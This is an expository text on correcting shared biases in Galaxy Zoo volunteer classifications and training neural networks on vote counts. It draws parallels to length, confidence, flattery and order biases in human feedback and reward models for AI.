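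The monochrome images were also a check on whether volunteers had learned to judge by colour, even though the tutorial told them to use shape. If they had, they would have missed the blue ellipticals that Schawinski was looking for.

Lintott and colleagues compared the monochrome images with the mirrored colour images, which served as a control because mirroring should not affect whether a galaxy looks elliptical. The average share of votes for "elliptical" was 55% in colour and 56% in monochrome. The difference was too large to be chance but small enough to ignore for most purposes. The share of votes for "merger" also rose in monochrome, from 3.7% to 4.0%, presumably because colour helps people see that two overlapping galaxies are separate.

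The original votes would have been a poor control, because volunteers became more cautious about reporting spirals while the test was running. Spirals received 32.4% of the votes on the original images and 30.1% on the mirrored ones, a larger change than removing colour caused. Social scientists call it the Hawthorne effect when people change their behaviour because someone is studying them. Lintott and colleagues later published the votes from before and during the test separately.

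A developer who tests annotators for bias should collect labels for the altered and unaltered items at the same time, from the same people. If this month's test is compared with last month's ordinary work, any difference could come from the annotators being more careful during the test.

### Correcting for distance

The largest bias that Galaxy Zoo volunteers shared was a tendency to call distant spirals elliptical, because the pictures of them showed less detail. Distant galaxies are fainter, and the site enlarged them to look as big on the screen as near ones. Professional astronomers and software have the same difficulty, although an expert may be more likely to say that a picture is too poor to judge.

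Bamford and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo: the dependence of morphology and colour on environment*, estimated the size of this effect. They measured distance by redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, and sorted galaxies into groups with similar distance, true brightness and physical size. For each brightness and size, they took the nearest group with at least 30 galaxies and assumed that its ratio of elliptical to spiral votes was accurate. They smoothed these ratios into a baseline and compared the more distant groups with it:

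*C* = log₁₀(average ratio at this distance / average ratio nearby)

corrected ratio for one galaxy = original ratio / 10^*C*

Take an invented galaxy with 24 votes for elliptical and 16 for spiral, a ratio of 1.5. Among galaxies of the same brightness and size, suppose the average ratio is 3 at this distance and 1 nearby. Then 10^*C* is 3, and the corrected ratio is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The elliptical fraction drops from 0.60 to 0.33, and the spiral fraction rises from 0.40 to 0.67. The correction has reversed the majority. (When some people choose other answers, the full formula has an extra term for their votes.)

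Distant samples contain mostly luminous galaxies, which are more often elliptical. Without matching on true brightness, the correction would treat this real difference as an error by the volunteers.

For Galaxy Zoo 2, Willett and colleagues extended the method to questions with several answers. They estimated a separate multiplier *K* for each pair of answers. If *f* is an original vote fraction, the corrected fraction for answer *i* is

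*p*(*i*) = 1 / (1 + sum over the other answers *j* of *K*(*j*, *i*) × *f*(*j*) / *f*(*i*))

The question about odd features has seven answers and therefore 21 pairs of answers, many of which have too few galaxies for a reliable estimate. The team made no correction for those pairs.

The correction assumes that the true mix of shapes, for a given brightness and size, does not change with distance. Light from distant galaxies left them earlier, so if galaxies had changed since then, the correction would remove the real change along with the bias. Bamford and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that most of their galaxies span only about 1.5 billion years, a tenth of the universe's history in which galaxies changed little. They acknowledged that the ratio of red to blue galaxies might have changed by about 30% over that time, though the figure was very uncertain. The correction also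 does not remove any bias that affects near and distant galaxies equally, such as the preference for anticlockwise spirals.

The original correction matched average votes across distances, which was not enough for astronomers who select galaxies above a threshold vote fraction. Hart, Bamford and colleagues (2016) found in *Galaxy Zoo: comparing the demographics of spiral arm number* that corrected fractions for distant galaxies bunched in the middle, with too few near 0 and 1. The share of galaxies above a threshold could therefore still change with distance even when the average did not.

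Galaxy Zoo's revised method adjusts the vote fractions of distant galaxies so that their whole distribution matches that of near galaxies of the same brightness and size. It ranks each group by vote fraction, then gives each distant galaxy the fraction of the near galaxy at the same rank. In one example, only 18% of volunteers had seen features in a distant galaxy, but it still ranked above about 80% of its group. The near galaxy at that rank had a fraction of 0.65, so the method raised the distant galaxy's fraction from 0.18 to 0.65.

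The method can't help a galaxy if nobody reported the feature, because there are no votes to scale up. It can also overcorrect the nearer galaxies in each group, which need less adjustment than the farther ones. To reduce this problem, Hart and colleagues also fitted smooth curves to the votes, then used whichever version matched the nearby galaxies better. Both versions assume that blurring leaves galaxies in roughly the same order, which is a stronger assumption than that the average stays constant.

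Hubble Space Telescope images show galaxies from so long ago that astronomers expect the mix of shapes to have changed since then. Willett, Galloway and colleagues (2017), in *Galaxy Zoo: morphological classifications for 120 000 galaxies in HST legacy imaging*, therefore measured the bias by experiment. They altered images of 288 nearby galaxies to look as they would at much greater distances, and had volunteers classify the altered images. Each galaxy was the same in every version, so any drop in votes for "features" came from the change in the image.

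This replaced the assumption about history, but it worked for only 17% of the galaxies beyond the distance at which corrections began. For another 27%, the same low vote could come from a real elliptical or a disc whose details had faded, so the researchers could give only a range. The other 56% had no known distance or too few comparable test images.

### Length, tone, flattery and order in AI feedback

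Annotators and the reward models trained on their choices can share biases too. Recent studies mostly measure bias in reward models, where it may come from the annotators, how developers selected the data, or training. The simplest measures count features of the text. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type, all of which can affect a reward model's score.

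*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for length bias. Each school mathematics question had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a longer version of the correct one (477 words). A model with no length bias should choose the correct solution equally often in either version. An older model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually chose the correct one when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

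When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Given two wrong answers, all five models scored the one stated without hedging higher. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to sound certain when it is guessing.

Fein and colleagues also found that the models still favoured flattery, and that the order of the answers affected scores in both free text and multiple-choice questions. Flattery was harder for them to remove than the other biases they already knew about. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that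 did not, after allowing for the model and the post. This suggests that a penalty on length could reward flattery by accident, though it doesn't measure how much annotators like flattery.

### Which biases have a mirror test

The mirror test worked because the astronomers knew how the right answer should change when an image was flipped. Researchers can check human feedback the same way by swapping the order of two replies, because the better reply is still better when it appears second.

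A developer can measure the bias toward the first reply by showing the same two replies in both orders. Suppose 65% of annotators choose A when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.62 and −0.20 between A and B. If coming first adds the same bonus to either reply, the real gap is the average of the two, 0.21, and the bonus is half the difference between them, 0.41, or about twice the real gap. Without the bonus, about 55% would choose A.

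Developers can often correct for annotators' shared bias towards a reply's position without measuring it, by showing the replies in random order. The bias then favours reply A for some annotators and reply B for others, so it becomes random error that more votes can reduce. Randomising the order takes almost no effort and works even when only one person judges each pair.

Length has no such test, because a developer can add words to a reply but nobody can guarantee that the longer version is equally good. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring only that padding not decide whether a correct solution beats a wrong one. That standard makes sense for arithmetic, but not for a letter of condolence, which has no correct version.

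Annotators may share a preference for answers that sound confident. A developer can check for this on questions with known answers, where a plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a confident wrong one. Without a known answer, the developer can't tell whether an annotator has rewarded confidence or knowledge.

A developer could test for flattery by asking the same factual question on behalf of users with opposite opinions, since the answer should not depend on the user's opinion. The test is less useful for personal advice, because sometimes the user is right and a good reply should say so.

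### Correcting for length

The nearest equivalent to the distance correction is to find how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtract the average effect:

corrected score = original score − *g* × length

Here *g* is the estimated increase in score for each extra word. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 for every 100 words, a 300-word reply scores 4.0, and a 100-word reply scores 3.2. The corrected scores are 2.5 and 2.7, so the short reply now ranks higher. That improves the ranking if the extra 200 words are padding, but not if they contain a warning about a drug.

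Astronomers could subtract the whole effect of distance because they had reason, independent of the votes, to think that the true mix of shapes was constant. To do the same for length, a developer would have to know how often longer replies really are better. The table assumes that the longer reply wins 60% of comparisons and gives the shared bias, on the scale of Bradley–Terry scores, under three assumptions about how often it really is better.

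| Longer reply really is better in | Shared bias towards length | Correct adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0.41 | Lower the scores of longer replies |
| 60% of pairs | 0 | None |
| 70% of pairs | −0.44 | Raise the scores of longer replies |

The votes are identical in every row, so collecting more of them would not show which row is right. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that many sets of scores fit the same preference data, so a misleading feature can be impossible to distinguish from one that matters.

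Developers have tried several ways to correct for the association between reply length and preference, and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists some of them. They can balance the training data for length or penalise long replies during training. A method called ODIN trains separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score. All of these require developers to decide how much of the association is undeserved.

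A correction that removes the association between score and length on average can still fail on particular prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that adjusts a reward model's scores for length after training. Across a set of general prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared replies to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter replies, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On mathematics questions, all five favoured longer replies.

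Hard questions tend to need longer replies, so pooling replies to different prompts mixes the effect of length with the effect of the question. Bamford and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by comparing only galaxies of equal brightness and size. The closest equivalent for AI feedback is to compare replies to the same prompt, though those replies can still differ in many ways besides length.

A length correction can also strengthen another bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using a reward model and a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the highest penalty.

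| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Share of trivia questions answered correctly | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because phrases expressing doubt make replies longer, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the replies would have thought the correction had worked.

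This was one small model with one reward model, and other combinations may behave differently. But few developers would know if theirs did. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of replies can show which has happened, even if the true quality of every reply is known, because that depends on what the language model writes after training on the corrected scores. They recommend training or selecting replies with the corrected scores, then measuring quality, length, confidence and flattery in the results.

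Training pushes a chatbot's replies towards whatever the reward model still scores too highly after a correction. Galaxy Zoo's catalogues don't have this problem, because correcting the labels doesn't change the galaxies.

Controlled edits are a better starting point than an average of ordinary votes. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' internal activity on short and padded versions of the same correct solution, then removed the part that differed. This reduced the length bias in both directions without making the models worse at recognising correct solutions of normal length. The padded solutions, like the artificially dimmed galaxies, changed one thing while keeping the right answer the same. Lamparth and colleagues later used the correction to choose among several replies, which improved the results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

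## Training neural networks on vote counts

Debiasing can only adjust existing votes, and telescopes photograph galaxies faster than people can classify them. Walmsley and colleagues estimated that collecting 40 classifications for each of the 314,000 galaxies in Galaxy Zoo DECaLS would take about eight years. Galaxy Zoo's astronomers therefore train neural networks on volunteers' votes to predict how volunteers would answer questions about galaxies that few or no people have looked at.

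Training a network means adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the examples. Astronomers have tried fitting the predictions to the winning answer, to the vote fraction, and to the number of votes for each answer.

### Winning answers and vote fractions

Banerji and colleagues (2010) trained a neural network on classifications from the first Galaxy Zoo. Its inputs were a few measurements that astronomers had already made of each galaxy, such as its colour and how concentrated its light was, rather than images. The network learned which measurements went with which classification, so it could not learn about features that the measurements left out.

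In 2014 Sander Dieleman won a Galaxy Zoo contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with a convolutional network that worked directly from pixels. This kind of network learns during training which small patterns to look for in an image and how they combine into larger ones. Entrants received about 62,000 labelled galaxies from Galaxy Zoo 2 and had to predict the vote fraction for every answer in the decision tree. The contest scored predictions by squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and actual fractions.

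Domínguez Sánchez and colleagues (2018) also trained a network on images from Galaxy Zoo 2, but with a simpler target. They chose galaxies on which volunteers had mostly agreed and used the majority answer as the label. This avoids doubtful labels but discards every galaxy on which volunteers were divided. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but the training doesn't make 0.7 mean that 70% of volunteers would say yes.

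Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2020) made both criticisms in *Galaxy Zoo: Probabilistic Morphology through Bayesian CNNs and Active Learning*. They also objected to training on vote fractions already corrected for distance, as Domínguez Sánchez and colleagues had done. A corrected fraction estimates how a galaxy would look from nearby, but the network has only the blurred picture. Two pictures could look the same but have different targets because one galaxy was farther away. The team therefore trained on the original votes and left the correction for later.

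They also converted the images to greyscale. Smooth galaxies tend to be red, so a network trained on colour images might learn to classify a galaxy as smooth because it was red. Any later study of how colour relates to shape would then partly measure the network's reliance on colour.

### Four votes out of five, or 32 out of 40

A vote fraction of 0.8 could mean 4 votes out of 5 or 32 out of 40. Squared error doesn't depend on the number of votes, so if the network predicts 0.5, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 in both cases.

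However, 32 "yes" votes out of 40 are much stronger evidence than four out of five that most volunteers would say "yes". If only half of all possible volunteers would say "yes" to a question, five of them would still give exactly four "yes" votes about 16% of the time, but forty would give exactly 32 only about once in 14,000 tries. The five votes are 2.6 times as probable under a prediction of 0.8 as under a prediction of 0.5, while the forty votes are about 2,200 times as probable.

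This difference matters because the number of votes varies widely within Galaxy Zoo. Nearly every galaxy in Galaxy Zoo 2 had about 40 answers to the first question, but most later questions had only around ten.

Walmsley, Smith and colleagues built the number of votes into the loss. If *k* out of *N* volunteers gave an answer and the network predicts a fraction *f*, the loss is

loss = −[*k* ln *f* + (*N* − *k*) ln(1 − *f*)]

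This is the negative logarithm of the probability of getting *k* votes from *N* people, apart from a constant. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0.8 now raises the loss by 0.96 when the votes are 4 out of 5, and by 7.7 when they are 32 out of 40. The network can learn from galaxies with few votes without any one of them making its predictions much worse.

A network trained on the smooth-or-featured question predicted vote fractions with a typical error of 0.10. A second network, trained on the bar question, had a typical error of 0.15.

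The networks' predictions were also overconfident. To reduce this, the researchers used dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units, and averaged 30 predictions made with different units switched off. The averaged predictions implied that the fraction of volunteers who reported a bar would be within 0.2 of the predicted fraction for 2,320 of 2,500 test galaxies. The actual number was 2,075, so the estimate was about 12% too high. Without averaging, it was 23% too high.

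Part of the trouble was that the network output a single fraction for each galaxy, which could not represent that a galaxy probably has a bar but the picture is unclear. The formula also penalizes mistakes near 0 and 1 very heavily. If 36 out of 40 people say "yes", a prediction of 0.9 gives that result a probability of 0.21, but a prediction of 0.99 gives it 0.0006. The networks learned to avoid extreme predictions even for galaxies on which nearly everyone agreed.

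### The Dirichlet-multinomial loss

For Galaxy Zoo DECaLS, Walmsley and colleagues changed the output from one fraction to a distribution over all possible fractions. On a yes-or-no question, the network gives two positive numbers, *a* for "yes" and *b* for "no". The probability it assigns to each possible fraction *ρ* (rho) of "yes" votes is proportional to

*ρ*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *ρ*)^(*b* − 1)

The average of this distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a larger *a* + *b* makes it narrower. Outputs of 8 and 2 give a fraction of about 0.8, plus or minus 0.12, while outputs of 80 and 20 give the same fraction, plus or minus 0.04.

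The loss then depends on how probable the network made the votes that volunteers actually cast. Walmsley, Bowles and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images*, give the calculation as an average over every possible fraction:

P(*k* out of *N*) = ∫ P(*k* out of *N*, if the fraction is *ρ*) × P(*ρ*) d*ρ*

The integral has an exact solution, which is easiest to follow as draws from a bag. The bag starts with 8 "yes" tokens and 2 "no" tokens. For each volunteer, a token is drawn at random to stand for their vote, then put back along with another of the same kind. The extra tokens are needed because each vote is evidence about the unknown fraction, so a "yes" makes another "yes" more likely.

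Suppose the network outputs 8 and 2, and 4 out of 5 volunteers say "yes". The probability of four "yes" votes followed by a "no" is

8/10 × 9/11 × 10/12 × 11/13 × 2/14 = 0.066

The "no" could come in any of five positions, each with the same probability, so the total probability is 5 × 0.066, or about 0.33. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this, about 1.11.

The table compares four possible outputs for both sets of votes.

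| Outputs for "yes" and "no" | Average fraction | Probability of 4 out of 5 | Probability of 32 out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.067 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |

With five votes, it makes little difference which distribution the network outputs. With forty votes, the narrow distribution around the wrong fraction does about 280 times worse than the narrow one around the right fraction, and about 30 times worse than the wide one around the same wrong fraction. A network therefore gets a lower loss by giving a narrow distribution when it is right and a wide one when it is likely to be wrong.

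For a question with three or more answers, the network outputs one number per answer, and the bag holds one kind of token per answer. The distribution over fractions is a Dirichlet distribution and the votes follow a multinomial one, so the loss is called the Dirichlet-multinomial loss.

Walmsley and colleagues kept every output between 1 and 100. Values below 1 can produce a distribution with peaks at 0 and 1, which implies that either nearly all volunteers or almost none would choose a given answer. Values far above 100 imply more certainty than a galaxy image can justify. The limits may pull the most extreme predictions slightly towards the middle, but astronomers rarely care whether a bar is very likely or almost certain.

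### Questions that nobody answered

If every volunteer calls a galaxy smooth, none of them is asked whether it has a bar. A network trained on vote fractions then has no target for the bar question, because zero votes out of zero is undefined. Recording the fraction as 0 would train the network as if volunteers had looked for a bar and found none.

The Dirichlet-multinomial loss doesn't have this problem. If nobody answers a question, the only possible result is zero votes for every answer, which has a probability of 1 whatever the network predicts. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the question adds nothing to the loss and has no effect on training.

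The loss for a whole galaxy is the sum of the losses for its questions:

total loss = loss(smooth?) + loss(edge-on?) + loss(bar?) + …

One network can therefore learn the whole decision tree. In the 2020 study, the bar network failed to learn until the researchers removed every galaxy with fewer than ten answers to the bar question, which left 56,048 for training and testing. The DECaLS network, by contrast, could use any galaxy with at least three classifications. Learning the questions together also helps because they are related, so learning to recognise spiral arms, for example, helps a network count them.

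Adding the losses treats the answers to different questions as independent, which isn't quite true, since the same people give them. The network also predicts an answer to every question for every galaxy, even when the question doesn't apply, such as the number of arms on a galaxy that has no arms. The published catalogue therefore includes an estimate of how many volunteers would have reached each question, so that astronomers can ignore the meaningless predictions. The team left out the question about rare or odd features because volunteers could tick several answers.

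### How well the DECaLS network did

Galaxy Zoo DECaLS collected about 7.5 million classifications. About 140,000 galaxies received at least 30 each, and the other 174,000 received about five each. The final network was trained on 249,581 galaxies that volunteers had classified using the newest version of the questions, and was then used to make predictions for all 314,000.

The next table compares its predictions with the volunteers' most popular answer for test galaxies with at least 34 classifications. A galaxy is "confident" if one answer received more than 80% of the vote.

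| Question | Accuracy, all relevant galaxies | Accuracy, confident galaxies | Share of galaxies that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or featured? | 94% | over 99.9% | 31% |
| Edge-on disc? | 99% | 99.8% | 92% |
| Spiral arms? | 93% | 99.2% | 71% |
| Bar? | 82% | 99.4% | 19% |
| How tightly wound? | 78% | 99.1% | 11% |
| How many arms? | 77% | 98.6% | 33% |
| Merging? | 88% | 99.9% | 27% |

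For most questions, the figure of about 99% applies to only a minority of galaxies, and these are the easy ones. The lower figures do not always reflect poor predictions. If 21 of 40 volunteers see a weak bar and 19 see none, a network that predicts an even split has done well but has about an even chance of being marked wrong.

The team had mistakenly uploaded 387 galaxies more than once, which allowed a fairer test. Each had over 75 classifications, enough to show quite precisely how the whole crowd would vote. The researchers measured how far the network's predictions were from these galaxies' vote fractions, then discarded votes at random until the fractions from the remaining votes were equally far off. The network was as accurate as 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question. Walmsley and colleagues remark that this makes it slightly superhuman in a strict sense, since it predicts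 the crowd's answers better than any one person does.

The researchers also checked whether astronomers would reach the same conclusion from the network's predictions as from volunteers' votes. An earlier study had found that spiral galaxies with large central bulges do not have more tightly wound arms, contrary to a common view. The researchers found the same result using votes for 5,378 galaxies and predictions for 43,672.

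### Choosing which galaxies to label

If volunteers can classify only some of the galaxies, it makes sense to show them the ones whose labels would improve the network most. This is called active learning.

It might seem best to pick galaxies for which the network predicts an even split. But some galaxies really do divide people evenly, and collecting forty votes to confirm this would teach the network little. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues instead looked for galaxies on which different versions of the network made confident predictions that disagreed. They created the versions with dropout, then calculated

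informativeness = (uncertainty of the averaged prediction) − (average uncertainty of the separate predictions)

The uncertainty here is entropy, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain result has 0. The table shows this calculation for two versions of a network predicting one volunteer's vote.

| Predicted chance of "yes" | Uncertainty of the average | Average uncertainty | Informativeness |
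|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

In the last row, at least one version must be badly wrong, and volunteers' votes would show which.

The researchers tested active learning on old votes from Galaxy Zoo 2. For the smooth-or-featured question, they began with 256 random galaxies and repeatedly added the 128 most informative ones. At best, the network needed 256 new galaxies to reach the same error as with 640 chosen at random, which is 60% fewer. For bars, the reduction was about 35%. Active learning did better than random selection in all four runs of each test, but its advantage disappeared once the network had around 3,000 galaxies for the first question or 6,000 for bars. The researchers suspect that their network was too small to make use of more.

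Part of the gain came from a more balanced training set. Most galaxies in the catalogue are smooth, so a random sample contains many near-duplicates, whereas the method picked more galaxies with features.

Galaxy Zoo started using the method on DECaLS images in June 2019. In each round, the team retrained the network, ranked a random 32,768 unclassified galaxies and uploaded the top 1,000. Volunteers then took one to four weeks to give each of these about 40 classifications, while galaxies not selected got about five. The team ranked only a subset at a time partly to save computation, and partly because the galaxies with the very highest scores were often too unusual to be of much use for training.

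The system selected only 6,939 galaxies, and most of the galaxies with 40 votes had received them before it was switched on. Walmsley and colleagues had no clear measurement of whether active learning improved the final network. It did make the sample harder to use, because astronomers who need a random selection have to leave out the galaxies it selected. The simulations are good evidence that the method works when labels are scarce, but it may have made little difference when the network had a quarter of a million galaxies to learn from.

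### Zoobot and the combined labels

The software behind the DECaLS predictions became Zoobot, which Galaxy Zoo has since retrained for a series of telescopes. In 2023 the project released predictions for 8.7 million galaxies from the DESI Legacy Surveys, which cover much more of the sky than DECaLS. Galaxy Zoo said that at least 105,459 people had contributed votes and that the catalogue was about ten times larger than any previous detailed one.

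Galaxy Zoo's questions have changed from project to project, which used to make it hard to train one network on all the votes. The treatment of unanswered questions also solved this problem, because a galaxy imaged by the Hubble Space Telescope has no votes on questions that only DECaLS volunteers were asked. Walmsley, Bowles and colleagues combined 842,000 images from five telescopes, with more than 100 million volunteer answers to 88 questions.

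They used this collection to test whether more labels or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, would improve its results. Increasing the training set from about 123,000 images to 492,000 improved results on every question and for every network design they tried. Adding parameters helped with some harder questions, such as counting spiral arms, but not with questions about bars, and brought little benefit beyond about 100 million parameters. They could not test larger collections because no more human labels existed.

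The combined training also helped with new tasks. On five of them, including finding faint debris from collisions, the network made an average of 31% fewer errors than one trained only on everyday photographs. For images from the James Webb Space Telescope, one astronomer labelled 500 galaxies, and the network made about half as many errors as one that had never been trained on galaxies. Small teams can therefore benefit from votes that volunteers cast years earlier on different questions.

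Altering existing images is an easy substitute for collecting new labels, since a galaxy has the same shape when rotated or flipped. Butterworth and Spindler (2026), in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*, retrained an older version of Zoobot on up to 230,000 DECaLS images with different kinds of alteration. The altered copies generally helped, but much less as the number of real images grew, and elaborate alterations helped little more than simple ones.

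The labels are now public in a form other researchers can easily use. Walmsley's *GZ Campaign Datasets* keeps each project's images and votes separate, while *Galaxy Zoo Evo* (Walmsley, Bamford and colleagues, 2025) is a combined set of a million labelled images. Combining labels still takes care because the projects revised both their questions and their answers to suit each telescope, as *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model to Better Recognize Galaxy Morphology* (2026) points out. Researchers also still use the oldest votes. *Deep learning from the crowd* (2026) uses 667,944 galaxies from the first Galaxy Zoo, with an average of 38 votes each.

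### Cosmic Dawn and Euclid

Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn, which ran from October 2022 to May 2023, used Zoobot's predictions to choose which images to stop showing volunteers. Volunteers first gave at least 40 classifications to each of 16,671 images from the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii, and the team retrained Zoobot on these classifications. For the other 30,676 images, the project stopped collecting votes whenever Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would choose "features or disk". The team retrained Zoobot every week on the new votes.

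Pearson and colleagues report that 78% of the images in the second group left the site early. Images in that group needed an average of 14 classifications instead of 40, and 528 received none. Volunteers also saw fewer featureless blobs, which the team hoped would make the work more enjoyable. Unlike the DECaLS system, this one favoured galaxies that probably had visible features, whether or not the network would learn anything from them.

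This saving made it easier to miss gravitational lenses, which are rare and scientifically valuable. Zoobot had not been trained to find them, and its rule took no account of them. The team therefore used a mobile app to show volunteers 22,587 images that had not been fully classified, and asked only whether each contained a lens. Experts accepted 57 lenses and possible lenses across the whole project, and 21 of these, more than a third, were found only through the app.

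Zoobot's predictions also looked less accurate than before. On fully classified images, the average gap between predicted and actual vote fractions was below 0.1 for only 19 of 44 answers. But many of the large gaps came from questions that very few volunteers had answered for a given galaxy. When Pearson and colleagues counted only galaxies with at least five responses to a question, the average gap fell to about 0.12 or less for nearly every answer. They also report perfect accuracy on the first question when volunteers were confident, but they tested the final network on images it had trained on, so this result is weak evidence of its accuracy on new galaxies.

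Astronomers have also used Zoobot on images from Euclid, a space telescope that is meant to detect 1.5 billion galaxies over six years. It made errors mainly when between 40% and 60% of volunteers would choose an answer, which is also when a few votes can change the most popular answer.

### Errors the network inherits

Zoobot learns to predict volunteers' answers, which do not always reflect a galaxy's real shape. Most random errors do not carry over to the network, because correct votes on thousands of similar galaxies outweigh a wrong click on one. This is how the DECaLS network could match about ten volunteers after training mostly on galaxies with around five votes.

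Networks learn the errors that volunteers share, because those errors recur across similar galaxies. If blurring hides spiral arms from many volunteers, a network that predicted votes perfectly would predict the low vote for spiral arms that the blurred picture gets. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues intended this, because they wanted predictions that behaved like volunteers' votes so that astronomers could correct both for distance in the same way.

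The network also learns volunteers' mistakes that are unrelated to distance. Volunteers sometimes mistake an edge-on disc for a cigar-shaped elliptical, and a network trained on their votes will tend to do the same. The wording of the questions affects its predictions too. A network trained on the old yes-or-no bar question would miss many of the weak bars that volunteers missed.

Changing how images are prepared can keep a network from learning some of the errors that volunteers share, such as their slight preference for anticlockwise spirals. During training, the software flips images at random but keeps the same votes, so the network can't learn a consistent link between a spiral's direction and its votes. Using greyscale images similarly made it harder for the network to copy any habit of judging by colour, but later versions of Zoobot use colour images.

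Testing a network against volunteers' votes can't reveal errors it learned from those votes. If both the volunteers and the network label a distant spiral "smooth", the test counts the network's answer as correct. Finding the mistake requires outside evidence, such as a sharper image of the same galaxy. When volunteers reclassified 33,124 galaxies using the deeper DECaLS images, the share of votes for "features" rose by a median of 0.13 among those that had been ambiguous in Galaxy Zoo 2. A network trained only on the older images and votes could not have learned what was visible only in the deeper ones.

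Cosmic Dawn's published votes are not corrected for distance. The usual method assumes that galaxies have not changed, which is unsafe at these distances, and about a fifth of the images had no usable distance estimate. Pearson and colleagues offer the votes as training data for networks that will classify images from newer telescopes. Those networks will learn to call some distant discs smooth unless their developers find another way to correct for distance.

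## Using vote counts in reward models, and training against them

Most reward models learn from one winner per comparison, but a developer with several votes on each pair could train on the vote counts, as Galaxy Zoo does, with only small changes to the loss. The two fields differ more in how they use the trained model. Astronomers use a network's predictions as they are, while AI developers train a language model to raise the reward model's scores.

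### A comparison that splits 6 to 4

Suppose ten annotators compare replies A and B, and six choose A. The reward model scores each reply, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between the scores into *p*, the model's estimate of the chance that an annotator prefers A. The table gives four possible losses.

| What the loss uses | Loss | Prediction with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| The winner | −ln *p* | *p* = 1, an unlimited score gap |
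| The vote share | −[0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)] | *p* = 0.6, a gap of 0.41 |
| The vote counts | −[6 ln *p* + 4 ln(1 − *p*)] | The same, with ten times the influence on training |
| The counts and a predicted spread | −ln P(6 votes out of 10, given *a* and *b*) | An average of 0.6, with as little spread as possible |

If the gap widens from 0.41 to 3, the winner-only loss falls from 0.51 to 0.05, so training with that loss pushes the model to treat a close decision as a clear win. The vote-share loss rises from 0.67 to 1.25 for the same change.

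In practice, other comparisons limit the gap. If annotators would split 60–40 on many similar pairs, ten votes give A a majority in about 63% of them and B in 17%, with ties in the rest. Ignoring the ties, a model trained on majority labels learns that A wins 79% of the time, a gap of 1.34. Training on one randomly chosen vote per pair would give the correct 60%, so developers who buy a single judgement per pair avoid this distortion. Soft labels, which keep the spread of votes, matter mainly to those who collect several votes per pair and merge them.

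Using counts also gives large samples more influence, as it does for galaxies. With very small samples, the vote share can easily reach an extreme. If three annotators all choose A, the share is 1 and the gap is again unlimited. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech, avoids this by adding one imaginary vote to each side, so three votes out of three become 4/5 and six out of ten become 7/12.

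The last version in the table is Galaxy Zoo's Dirichlet-multinomial loss, with outputs *a* for reply A and *b* for reply B. Outputs of 60 and 40 give the real result a probability of 0.24, and outputs of 6 and 4 give it 0.18. A confident mistake (90 and 10) gives it 0.015, and the same mistake with a wider spread (9 and 1) gives it 0.033, so a wide spread again reduces the loss when the model is wrong.

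This requires two or more votes on at least some pairs. The probability that a single annotator picks A is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.6 for outputs of 6 and 4 and also for 60 and 40. With only one vote per pair, the loss is therefore the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the model can't learn how wide the spread should be, however many pairs it trains on.

### Replies that divide people

A score gap also doesn't show why people disagree. The table shows two invented pairs judged on a five-step scale. If annotators had to pick a winner, about 60% would choose A in both pairs.

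| Judgement | Two similar replies | Two replies that divide people |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 19% |
| Tie | 77% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 7% | 15% |
| B much better | 0% | 16% |

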